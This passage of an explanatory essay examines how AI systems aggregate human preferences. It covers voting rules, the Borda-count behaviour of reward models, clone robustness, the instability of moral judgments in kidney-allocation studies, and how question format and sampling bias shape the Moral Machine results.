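People kept control in both systems, but at different stages. The Pittsburgh participants' answers determined the ranking automatically, but a dispatcher could then ignore the ranking. The lung committee could depart from the public's answers when proposing the weights, but once the network had adopted them, the formula ranked each patient. Pittsburgh participants could see how their group had ranked each recipient, whereas someone who took part in the lung exercise can't easily tell whether their answers mattered.

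Suggested Nonprofits, the Indiana system and the lung score all went into service, and all use fixed rules. A fixed rule is easier to run and explain than a vote, and it doesn't require an up-to-date model of every voter. But nobody has run a vote and a fixed formula side by side on live donations and asked the people who eat the food which they prefer, so the use of fixed rules doesn't show that voting produces worse decisions.

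## Does naming the voting rule make decisions more transparent?

Outsiders can check more about the Pittsburgh vote than about most automated decisions because its designers published how it works. Outsiders know that 23 people voted, that the three employees held 46 of the 100 votes, and that the rule was a weighted Borda count. Anyone with the predicted ballots could recount the points and confirm the result.

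Naming the rule also reveals its general properties. People can learn, without reading the software, that a weighted Borda count violates anonymity, that it never ranks a recipient above one that every voter prefers, and that a losing recipient's withdrawal can change the winner. They can object to any of these properties before the first delivery.

*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) describes a decision as a combination of ballots, rule and outcome, and calls it transparent to a person who has enough information to tell whether it meets their standard. Someone who only wants the Borda winner to win can check this from the ballots and the outcome. Someone who wants the charity to use the Borda count every time also needs to know the rule, which is harder to establish because different rules often choose the same winner.

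Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner if there isn't. Suppose a charity uses Black's rule to choose who receives each donation. For one donation there is no Condorcet winner, and the charity says that it chose the recipient by Borda count. That is true of this donation, but it is misleading because the charity would have overruled the Borda count if the ballots had produced a Condorcet winner who wasn't the Borda winner. An outsider would have to audit the software or compare many decisions to discover this.

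### Justifying a result from axioms

Someone who accepts that the points were added up correctly may still ask why points should decide the matter. Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, propose justifying the outcome by principles instead of by a rule. Each justification consists of a set of axioms and a step-by-step argument that every voting rule satisfying those axioms must choose this outcome on these ballots.

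Boixel, Endriss and Nardi, in *Displaying Justifications for Collective Decisions*, give an example in which five sommeliers rank three Italian wines:

| Ranking, from best to worst | Number of sommeliers |
|---|---|
| Amarone, Chianti, Brunello | 1 |
| Brunello, Chianti, Amarone | 1 |
| Chianti, Brunello, Amarone | 2 |
| Brunello, Amarone, Chianti | 1 |

Chianti beats each of the other wines by three votes to two, so Copeland's rule selects it. Under the Borda count, Chianti and Brunello tie with 6 points each. The axioms of neutrality, unanimity and reinforcement can justify this tie, provided the rule also treats all sommeliers alike. Unanimity here means that a wine can't win if everyone prefers a particular other wine to it. Reinforcement means that if two separate groups choose overlapping sets of winners and then vote together, the winners must be exactly the wines that both groups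 had chosen.

1. *Two of the sommeliers.* Take one who ranks the wines Chianti, Brunello, Amarone and the one who ranks them Brunello, Chianti, Amarone. Both prefer Chianti to Amarone, so Amarone can't win. The other two wines are in mirror-image positions, so neutrality requires that both win or neither does. Some wine has to win, so both do.
2. *The other three.* Their rankings are Chianti, Brunello, Amarone; Brunello, Amarone, Chianti; and Amarone, Chianti, Brunello. Renaming each wine as the next one in the cycle gives the same three ballots, so neutrality requires a three-way tie.
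3. *All five together.* The first group chose Chianti and Brunello, and the second chose all three wines. By reinforcement, the five sommeliers must choose Chianti and Brunello.

The argument never mentions the Borda count. Anyone who objects to the tie has to say which principle they reject.

A supporter of Chianti has an even shorter justification, the principle that a Condorcet winner should always win alone. The same ballots therefore support two outcomes. Boixel and Endriss prove that a single set of axioms can't justify two outcomes for the same ballots if at least one voting rule satisfies all the axioms. The two sides must therefore disagree about axioms, and no rule satisfies both reinforcement and the Condorcet principle in every election.

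An organisation could abuse this flexibility by deciding first and looking for suitable axioms afterwards, or by giving each group the justification that group will like best. Abramowitz and Mattei warn that such personalised explanations can give people conflicting accounts of how the same decision was made. A justification is more convincing if the organisation committed to the axioms before seeing the ballots.

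To find a justification, a computer lists the ways each axiom applies to possible ballots, adds the requirement that the desired outcome does not win, and looks for a minimal set of these statements that cannot all be true. With three voters and three options, Boixel and Endriss's program took 5 to 30 minutes. Without the Condorcet principle, it could justify the Condorcet winner in only 168 of the 204 such elections that have one. *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, by Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, later presented an algorithm fast enough for some practical decisions, but ranking hundreds of food charities is a far larger problem than ranking three wines. When the ballots are predictions, a justification shows only that the outcome follows from the predictions.

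### The vote inside a reward model

Developers of language models also combine many people's preferences, usually without naming a voting rule. They ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, fit a reward model (a single function that scores answers) to these comparisons, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats the comparisons as noisy reports of the same underlying quality, but when people actually disagree, fitting the scores amounts to holding a vote.

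If the developers know what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer, and the reward model can give each answer any score, the fitted scores rank the answers exactly by Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for training on human feedback in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking tournament results.

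The theorem uses a rescaled Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an answer y to an answer z drawn at random from the candidates:

Borda(y) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

If z happens to be y itself, the comparison counts as a tie, or one half. The proof has three steps.

1. *The model's predictions.* If r(y) is the score of answer y, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a share σ(r(y) − r(z)) of people prefer y to z, where σ is the logistic function. Fitting chooses the scores that make the actual comparisons most probable.
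2. *The condition for the best fit.* At the best fit, a tiny change in any one score brings no improvement. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every answer y, Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)). The model can be wrong about individual pairs, but it must get each answer's average right.
3. *Higher scores mean higher Borda counts.* The right-hand side is the same function for every answer, f(t) = average over z of σ(t − r(z)), evaluated at t = r(y). This function always rises with t, so one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

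The five voters from the start of this account show the effect. Three rank the answers a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. The best-fitting scores are about 0.62 for b, 0.31 for a and −0.93 for c. According to these scores, 42 percent of voters prefer a to b and 78 percent prefer a to c, but the true figure is 60 percent in both cases. The average of the two estimates is correct, as the proof requires, but an engineer using only the scores would wrongly conclude that most voters prefer b to a.

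Training can turn a small gap in scores into a large difference in behaviour. The idealised version of the standard method multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly the scores influence the language model, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 10, a language model that gave a and b equally often before training would give b about 21 times as often as a afterwards, even though three of the five voters prefer a.

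Developers can also change the voting rule while cleaning their data. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several people's opinions on each pair of answers and keep only the majority verdict. The share of people who prefer one answer to the other then becomes 0 or 1, so an answer's average share depends only on how many head-to-head contests it wins. Ranking answers by that average is Copeland's rule. With the same five voters, a now gets the highest score. Fitting scores to such one-sided verdicts requires the usual penalty on large scores, and Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof applies to fitting with that penalty.

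The Borda count is a reasonable rule, though critics complain that it rewards bland answers by favouring compromises. But developers who treat the fit as a measurement never have to choose or defend this trade-off, and the people comparing answers may not know they are voting.

Leaving the rule unnamed doesn't prevent manipulation either. If the three voters who prefer a falsely rank b last, a gets 6 Borda points, c gets 5 and b gets 4, so a wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who compare answers for a reward model have the same incentive to misreport.

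Real reward models behave only approximately as the theorem describes. They learn from a small fraction of the possible comparisons, and because every score depends on the same parameters, they can even violate unanimity. So an outsider who knows that developers used the Bradley–Terry model can't assume the reward model has the properties of the Borda count.

### When the same answer appears several times

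An answer's Borda count is an average over the candidates, so it depends on which candidates are included. Suppose the candidates for the five voters include four wordings of a, and people are evenly split between any two of these wordings. The table shows the average share of people who prefer each answer.

| Answer | One wording of a | Four wordings of a | Four wordings, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
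| a (each wording) | 57% | 53% | 57% |
| b | 63% | 52% | 63% |
| c | 30% | 35% | 30% |

Answer a overtakes b although nobody has changed their mind. Much of b's advantage came from beating c unanimously, and that contest now counts for less in the average. This is a practical problem because language models usually write the candidates and tend to produce many versions of the same few answers.

The last column shows a repair proposed in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). It weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. If a, b and c each represent a third of the space, the four wordings of a split its third and get a twelfth each. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights, which restores the original averages. The method is guaranteed to work for near-copies as well as exact ones if people's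 preferences change only gradually between similar answers.

In a synthetic test with answers about food, art and romance, adding near-copies substantially changed the ordinary reward model's scores for art and romance, while the weighted model's scores barely changed.

To set the weights, someone has to define the space of answers and decide how to measure distance in it, and these new choices affect the result. Two pieces of medical advice that differ only in the dose might count as near-copies under a measure based on wording. An answer that is the only one in a large region gets a large weight even if hardly anyone would want an answer from that region.

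### Disagreements that the reward model averages away

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college in the United States. If 80 percent of users come from richer families, most comparisons will favour leaving this information out, and the reward model will learn to give it a low score.

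Suppose the information benefits each low-income student by 10 units and harms every other student by 1 unit by wasting their time. Including it would benefit users by 1.2 units on average. The reward model can't detect this, because it receives neither the students' incomes nor the strength of their preferences. A separate model for each student would preserve the division between the groups, but comparisons alone still wouldn't show who cares more.

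Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. An answer does good on average if half of the users gain 3 units from it and half lose 1, but it does harm on average if half gain 1 and half lose 3. The users split evenly in both cases, so no method that receives only their choices can distinguish the two cases.

The researchers also tested hidden context in a public dataset of chatbot answer comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. People had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The original prompts revealed which standard applied, because the harmlessness half consisted mostly of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The experiment shows the possible effects of hidden context but does not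 measure how much damage it did in the original dataset.

They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. They also checked how often the models agreed with people about which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
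|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both combined, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model ranked the harmful answer higher about a quarter of the time, because a harmful answer that does what the user asked often counts as more helpful than a refusal. A single score has to weigh helpfulness against harm, but nobody decided how much each should count.

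For the last row, the researchers trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. The range is wide where the training data conflict, so developers can also use it to tell when something is missing from the inputs. Judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its range nearly halved the rate of harmful choices but lowered helpfulness by two points. The ranges alone didn't help, since the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1 percent of the time when it used average scores. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, which is in effect another voting rule that gives more influence to whichever standard or group rates an answer worst. That may be appropriate for dangerous requests but not for every topic on which people disagree.

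### The decisions outside the vote

Even a declared and carefully chosen rule covers only the last step of a virtual democracy. A recount can't show whether the predicted ballots match what people would have said. Voters can help check this in a linear model by inspecting their own weights, but nobody can read the billions of parameters in a reward model built on a large language model this way. Publishing the individual models would help outsiders but could expose the voters. In Pittsburgh, for example, a ballot worth 15 votes could only have come from one of the three employees.

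Naming the voting rule also doesn't show which features the designers left out, which groups they didn't invite, or which options they excluded before the vote, though any of these choices can change the winner.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists eight points in building and running an AI system at which people it affects could have a say. It suggests ways to do this at each point, mostly borrowed from existing work on voting.

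| Decision | How people could take part |
|---|---|
| Whether to allow the system for this use | Elect a short list of tests that it must pass, and set each pass mark at the median of people's proposals |
| What data to collect and keep | Vote on the mix of data types, and on which types to exclude |
| How to label the data | Use a richer voting rule than a simple majority, or keep the full spread of opinions |
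| What kind of model to build | Vote among the designs that can do the job, or let groups veto some of them |
| What to train the model to achieve | Vote on the balance between goals such as accuracy, cost and explainability |
| Which values to train into it | Elect a set of principles, much as voters elect a committee |
| Whether the finished system is good enough to use | Decide together whether it has met the agreed tests |
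| How to adjust its behaviour in use | Agree in advance on principles and on the mix of information sources, since a vote on each output would take too long |

The Pittsburgh participants had a say in some of these decisions, such as which factors to consider, but the researchers decided what kind of model to fit and how to recruit voters. Developers who train a language model on comparisons usually ask people only which of two answers is better.

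Voting on all eight decisions would be slow, and many of them require technical knowledge. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that organisations with expertise could represent the public on such questions, but they also warn that developers can use technical constraints as an excuse to ignore public opinion. They want how much weight each group gets to be decided democratically too, for instance by a council with expert advisers, though somebody would still have to choose the council.

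They also propose a way to test finished systems whose rules are unknown. Testers would give a system the same input twice, once with people's stated preferences and once without. If everyone prefers the output produced without their preferences, the system has violated unanimity. Testers could also leave out one group at a time to see whether any group does better by not taking part. Repeating these tests on many inputs would show how often a system violates an axiom. For software that behaves unpredictably, that rate is more informative than a pass or fail.

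Some axioms make poor tests. For example, a system that ignores everybody satisfies anonymity because it treats them all alike. The tests also require knowing which of two outputs each person would prefer. People can't judge thousands of outputs, so Bachmann and colleagues expect learned models to supply many of these judgments. Errors in those models could lead to missed violations or false ones.

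## Do people have stable moral preferences for a machine to learn?

A preference model treats each answer as evidence of a preference the person already had. But people might make up their minds while answering, and might answer differently a week later. Researchers have tested this mainly with kidney allocation, where the choice between two patients is easy to understand and the stakes are obvious.

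### Using people's answers to break ties

Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked members of the public how to choose among the tied sets.

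The researchers first asked 100 online workers which facts about patients a policy morally ought to consider. The workers most often named age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 workers then each judged all 28 possible pairs of eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

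Freedman and colleagues fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all 8,092 answers. They wrote the model in a form that gives each type of patient a positive score p:

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

Noothigattu and colleagues' warning about choice probabilities also applies to these scores. A patient whom people choose over another 90 percent of the time gets nine times the other's score without being worth nine times as much. Suppose two patients are identical except that one would live a month longer after the transplant. If 99 percent of people choose that patient, that patient's score is 99 times as high as the other's.

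If the scores measured value, one patient of the top type would be worth about 360 of the bottom type. Freedman and colleagues therefore used them only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score, so the scores never reduce the number of matches in any given round. The choice of patients can still affect later rounds by changing who is left waiting, but in simulations the program matched about the same share of patients overall with the scores as without them.

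They also tested whether the sizes of the scores mattered by replacing them with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. In simulations, this led to nearly the same matches. The order mattered a great deal. Without scores, the program found a kidney for about 62 percent of patients of every type, but with them it matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Most of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types.

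This system fits one set of scores to the workers' pooled judgments, as in a reward model. It does not model individual people or count their predicted ballots when a decision arises. Because every worker judged every pair, the fit ranks the patients by Borda count, for the reason given in the previous section.

Freedman and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and don't recommend using their scores on real patients. They acknowledge that people's moral judgments are inconsistent. Each worker saw each pair only once, so the study couldn't measure how often a worker would have changed their answer if asked again.

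### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people answered the same kidney cases consistently in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared every time. The researchers changed the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions on the screen to make repeated cases harder to recognise.

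The first study analysed the answers of 19 people and the second those of 52. In the second study, participants saw each repeated case twice per session. In one close case, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they would be able to work.

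Stability here means how often a person shown the same two patients repeatedly picks the one they favor overall. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80 percent stable.

| Repeated case, second study | How the answers divided | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three clear cases | at least 99% for one patient | 99.0–99.6% |
| First close case | 63% to 37% | 85.8% |
| Second close case (described above) | 53% to 47% | 86.4% |
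| Third close case | 72% to 28% | 87.9% |

In the close cases, people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time. Stability is the share of showings on which a person gives their usual answer, so it can't fall below 50 percent, and someone who tossed a coin at all 20 showings of a case would average about 59 percent. The departures therefore reflect more instability than it may seem. A person who is 86 percent stable would give different answers on two showings of the same case about 24 percent of the time. Only five of the 52 people answered each of the six cases the same way every time.

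Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the instability. When asked to confirm each choice, participants went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. In the second close case, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. The instability also didn't depend only on how many features differed, since one of the clear cases differed in all five and was still 99 percent stable.

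Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and used them to score both patients. The gap between the two scores was the best predictor of how stable the person's answers were, and smaller gaps went with less stable answers.

Unstable answers in close cases are a problem for machine learning because those cases are the most informative. A choice between two nearly equal patients reveals much more about how a person weighs one feature against another than a choice everyone finds obvious. An active-learning method that selects the pair whose outcome is least certain will therefore tend to select the questions with the least stable answers.

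Some of these people may have been indifferent rather than confused. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving can choose differently on different days without changing their values. A model that treats each choice as a real preference would be wrong about that person.

### Do people's whole models change?

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4 percent. People therefore seemed to agree with themselves across sessions only slightly more than they agreed with other people.

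This comparison makes people look less consistent than they are. Each single-session model was trained on about 60 answers, whereas the models used to compare different people were trained on all of a person's sessions. The researchers estimated the effect of limited data by simulating people who always applied one strict rule. Even these simulated people's single-session models agreed only 88.6 percent of the time. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's models could therefore come from having too few answers, and the rest probably comes from actual changes.

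Cousins and colleagues trained the two-stage model described earlier on these answers. It predicted choices barely better than logistic regression, perhaps partly because the answers were unstable, since no model can reliably predict a choice that a person makes differently from day to day.

In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what kind of change was happening. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, with each patient described by eight features. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. Their answers were less stable when they found a case difficult and when they based their decisions on many features.

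Models trained on different sessions agreed slightly less as the time between the sessions grew. The 147 participants whose answers and models were both stable relied more and more on their most important feature as the study went on. The 153 whose answers and models were both unstable kept using many features but changed how much each one mattered. Individual models trained with a Bradley–Terry method had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as the number of questions since the training data increased.

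People who relied on fewer features over time may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A designer should prefer their earlier answers in the first case and their later answers in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that no one can tell from the choices alone which explanation is right, because the data don't include people's reasons.

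All this instability appeared within about two weeks, in laypeople judging imaginary patients. Doctors might be more consistent, and opinions might change more over several years. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which tests language models on healthcare decisions, already treats unstable individual answers as a known feature of kidney studies.

### What people say when they explain their choices

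*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews in which twenty Americans talked through three comparisons and gave their reasons. Two of the comparisons came from the cases that had produced unstable answers in the repeat-question study.

Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were explaining it. One had said that a patient's ability to work should be irrelevant, but when faced with a hard case began to treat working hours as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six people said they were unsure about their decisions. Some wanted more information about the patients, which suggests another source of instability. A person who makes different assumptions about the missing information on different days may choose differently even if their values haven't changed.

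Half the participants applied thresholds or otherwise treated a feature non-linearly. The interviewers had explained that patients survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average, and several people decided that waiting time mattered only once it approached that range. For them, the difference between one and three years of waiting doesn't matter, but the difference between four and six may be decisive. A linear model has to give both differences the same weight.

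Some participants also weighed one feature differently depending on the others. Two thought that having children should count only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough for this to be likely. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other ways. A linear model can't represent either pattern, because it gives each feature a fixed weight.

Participants could also agree about a feature for different reasons. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, others because they thought people should bear responsibility for their past behaviour. Both would choose the lighter drinker in most comparisons, so the models learned from their choices might look identical. But if a patient had stopped drinking years ago, the first group would have little reason to object, while the second might still object.

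The interviews provide some support for linear models. When participants saw descriptions of five ways to decide, many chose weighing and adding up the features as the closest to their own. When asked for the weights, they could say which features mattered more but not by how much. A learning algorithm that returns a weight of 0.8 may be assigning a precise number to what the person holds only as a rough ranking.

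### What happens when people can choose equal treatment

People can also give stable answers to a question that leaves out the answer they would prefer. The Moral Machine website made visitors choose which group of people a driverless car should kill. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that this format can't easily reveal a wish to treat everyone equally.

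They tested the objection on 2,352 people from Britain and the United States, divided at random into two groups. One group had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other could also answer that cars should treat the two equally. In the first group, 87.7 percent chose to save women. In the second, 97.9 percent chose equal treatment.

A virtual democracy trained on the first group's answers would learn that most voters want to save women, and under any ordinary voting rule it would nearly always save them. Yet almost everyone in the second group wanted the car to ignore gender. The problem lies in the training questions, which gave people no direct way to state that view. The linear model can represent it by giving gender a weight of zero.

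Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if a website made people choose between killing a black person and killing a white one. The answers might reveal racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people wanted racist cars on the road. In a separate study, they asked 993 people to choose between two cars. One based its decision only on the situation, such as how many people would die, and the other also used age, gender and status. Participants chose the first car 89.9 percent of the time.

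Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who created the Moral Machine, replied in the same journal. They pointed out that in the question about age, for example, the options for saving only children or only elderly people included the word "kill", while the equal-treatment option did not. They argued that it would have been just as accurate to offer a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality was still 92.6 percent for gender and 84.7 percent for social status, but it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, and 53.1 percent now preferred to save people who were obeying the law.

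Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors who wanted to ignore age could have decided each dilemma by something else, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done this, the data would have shown no preference for the young. This is true, but visitors would have had to think of this strategy themselves.

The strongest part of the reply is data from the website itself. After the dilemmas, visitors could adjust nine sliders to show how much each consideration should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The data cover 585,531 people who moved at least one slider.

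| Consideration | Preference in the dilemmas | Most common slider position |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets, more lives, the young, lawful pedestrians | strong | not equal |
| Women, fit people, pedestrians over passengers, not swerving | weak | equal |
| People of high social status | clear | equal |

The views people expressed with the sliders agreed with their choices in the dilemmas on eight of nine considerations. The exception was social status, where their choices revealed a bias that they didn't endorse when they could state their view directly.

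Each slider started at the position suggested by the visitor's earlier answers, which may have kept people close to those answers. The pattern was similar when the researchers counted only sliders that people had moved, but the starting position may have influenced those people too.

The two sides still disagree about age. About 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas most people who set the slider favoured the young. The samples also differed, because Bigman and Gray recruited people to resemble the national populations, whereas the website's visitors chose to come. Awad and colleagues allow that people may have one stable set of preferences that each method partly captures, or preferences that are fragmented and not yet settled.

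### What a question format lets people express

Later studies have added an option to favor no one. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), which studies how people discuss a driverless-car dilemma with an AI teammate, includes a rule that treats all lives equally. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compare people with language models on kidney allocation cases where they can express indecision, for example by tossing a coin. People do so more often than the language models, so at least some people don't want to pick a patient in every case.

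Someone who would toss a coin between two patients may believe that age matters but that waiting time balances it in this case, whereas someone who wants equal treatment would give age zero weight in every case. A forced comparison records both views as a choice of one patient.

| Question format | What people can express | What they can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Forced comparison | Which option they would choose | Indifference, or that a feature should not count |
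| Comparison with a third answer | Indifference or equal treatment as well | Their reasons |
| One slider per feature | That a feature should count a lot, a little or not at all | Thresholds, or features that depend on each other |
| Interview | Reasons, doubts and conditions | Answers that a program can add up directly |

Freedman and colleagues partly dealt with the problem before their comparisons began. They asked people which features should not count, and kept only the features that had more supporters than opponents. But ten of their 100 participants said age should not count, and the comparisons gave people with that view no way to express it.

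Researchers can also ask people about results instead of individuals. Zilberstein and colleagues did this for heart transplants, and contrast it with earlier work that asked which patient should come first. A person who refuses to choose between a young and an old patient may still be willing to say how many years of life the whole system should give up to offer disadvantaged patients a better chance. A computer then has to find rules for individual patients that achieve what the person wants from the policy.

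More expressive formats take more effort to use. In *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, Robertson, Albiston and colleagues studied two American school districts that assign pupils using families' ranked lists of schools. Parents had to research the schools and turn complicated needs into a list, which was harder for those with less time and money. A list also couldn't express a wish for the district as a whole, such as less segregated schools, because each family ranked schools only for its own child. Robertson and colleagues note that San Francisco's district found segregation had increased under its version of the system and voted in 2018 to replace it.

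### When unstable answers cancel out

A supporter of virtual democracy could reply that instability in individuals doesn't matter because it is noise that cancels out when many people vote. This is correct if people waver independently and to the same degree.

Suppose that 60 percent of voters usually favour patient A and 40 percent usually favour patient B, and that everyone gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time. The expected vote for A is

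0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 0.572

A's majority shrinks from 60 to 57 percent. With 1,000 voters, random wavering typically moves the result by only about one percentage point, so A is almost certain to win, but with 25 voters, B wins about 15 percent of the time. The food charity in Pittsburgh had 23 voters, and three of them held nearly half the votes, so one employee's change of mind could affect the result.

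Independent wavering can still change the result if one side wavers more. Suppose 55 percent of voters mildly favour A and give that answer 80 percent of the time, while the other 45 percent strongly favour B and always choose it. A's expected share of the vote is 0.55 × 0.80, or 44 percent, and adding voters makes B's victory more certain. This pattern is plausible because Boerstler and colleagues found that people waver most when they see little difference between the patients. The result is not what the majority usually prefers, though some people would accept it because it favours the side with the firmer opinion.

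Voting does not correct for an influence that pushes everyone in the same direction. If people rely on fewer features as they get tired, the less prominent features lose weight in many models at once. When Freedman and colleagues asked participants which features should count, they gave age as an example, and 80 of the 100 participants named it. They acknowledge that the example probably influenced the answers, and asking more people with the same instructions would not have removed that influence.

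The forced choice between men and women is the clearest case. If the format creates the 87.7 percent majority for saving women, collecting a million more answers will only measure that majority more precisely. Repeating the question may not reveal the problem either, because people can give the same forced answer every time. To detect it, researchers have to ask the question in another form and see whether the answer changes.

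## What happens when the learned preferences are biased?

Like badly framed questions, preference models can push many predicted votes in the same direction if they learn from unrepresentative voters or predict some voters less accurately than others.

As with wavering answers, the effect of errors depends on whether they fall evenly on both sides. Suppose 60 percent of voters truly favour option A and 40 percent favour B. If the models misclassify one vote in ten on each side, A still gets 58 percent. But if they classify all of B's supporters correctly and mislabel a fifth of A's as supporters of B, A's expected share is 0.60 × 0.80, or 48 percent, and B usually wins. A still gets a majority by chance about 21 percent of the time with 100 voters, about 2 percent of the time with 1,000, and practically never with 10,000.

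Overall accuracy is similar in the two cases, since the models predict 90 percent of votes correctly in the first and 88 percent in the second, so a designer has to count the errors on each side separately to see the difference. If all the errors fall on the majority's side, a 60 percent majority disappears once the models mispredict more than a sixth of its votes, and a 55 percent majority disappears once they mispredict more than one in eleven.

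### Who answers the questions

The people who used the Moral Machine website selected themselves. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which presented the website's results in *Nature*, reports that about 70 percent of participants were male. Most had gone to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

The researchers point out that visitors to such websites are probably similar to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who will buy driverless cars first. But the cars will also endanger pedestrians who never visit these sites. Many of those pedestrians are old, and the visitors, who were mostly young, strongly preferred to spare the young.

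A large sample does not correct for this. If 52 percent of a population favours A, but A's supporters are a fifth less likely than everyone else to visit the website, A gets about 46 percent among a million visitors and is certain to lose. A random sample of 1,000 people would put A ahead about 90 percent of the time.

However, random selection is expensive, and some of the people selected will refuse. Awad and colleagues say that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would be extremely difficult even for a simple survey, and close to impossible for one that varies nine factors. Random selection also requires a list of people to draw from, and the food charity in Pittsburgh had no contact details for the people who ate the food.

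Stratified selection draws a fixed number of people from each group, so that a small group isn't underrepresented by chance. A group that makes up 2 percent of the population would get exactly 20 places out of 1,000, whereas simple random selection could easily give it 12 or 28. The designers have to decide which groups get a fixed number of places, and 20 people are still too few to show much about how opinions vary within a group.

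### What reweighting can correct

A cheaper remedy is to keep the volunteers and change how much each answer counts. If men give 70 percent of the answers but make up half the population, each man's answer counts as 50/70, or 0.71, and each woman's as 50/30, or 1.67. Weighting makes the result less precise because it depends heavily on fewer people. With these weights, 1,000 answers are only about as informative as 840 answers from a balanced sample.

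Awad and colleagues reweighted the responses of American participants who had filled in a survey about themselves. They divided people into 300 categories by age, gender, income and education, and weighted each category to match census data. Twenty categories had no participants, but these covered less than 4 percent of the population. Reweighting noticeably changed only one of the nine preferences, the one for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The five strongest preferences stayed in the same order.

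Consistent with this, they also found that age, gender, education, income, politics and religion all affected the strength of people's preferences but reversed none of them. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly. The imbalance in the sample may therefore matter less than its size suggests, at least for the direction of these nine averages.

Reweighting assumes that people who visited the website think like people of the same gender, age, income and education who didn't. If people who distrust driverless cars stayed away, weighting by age or gender won't restore their views. The test also covered only the United States, although the study compared 130 countries.

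### Differences between countries

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries by how similar their preferences were and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

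The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

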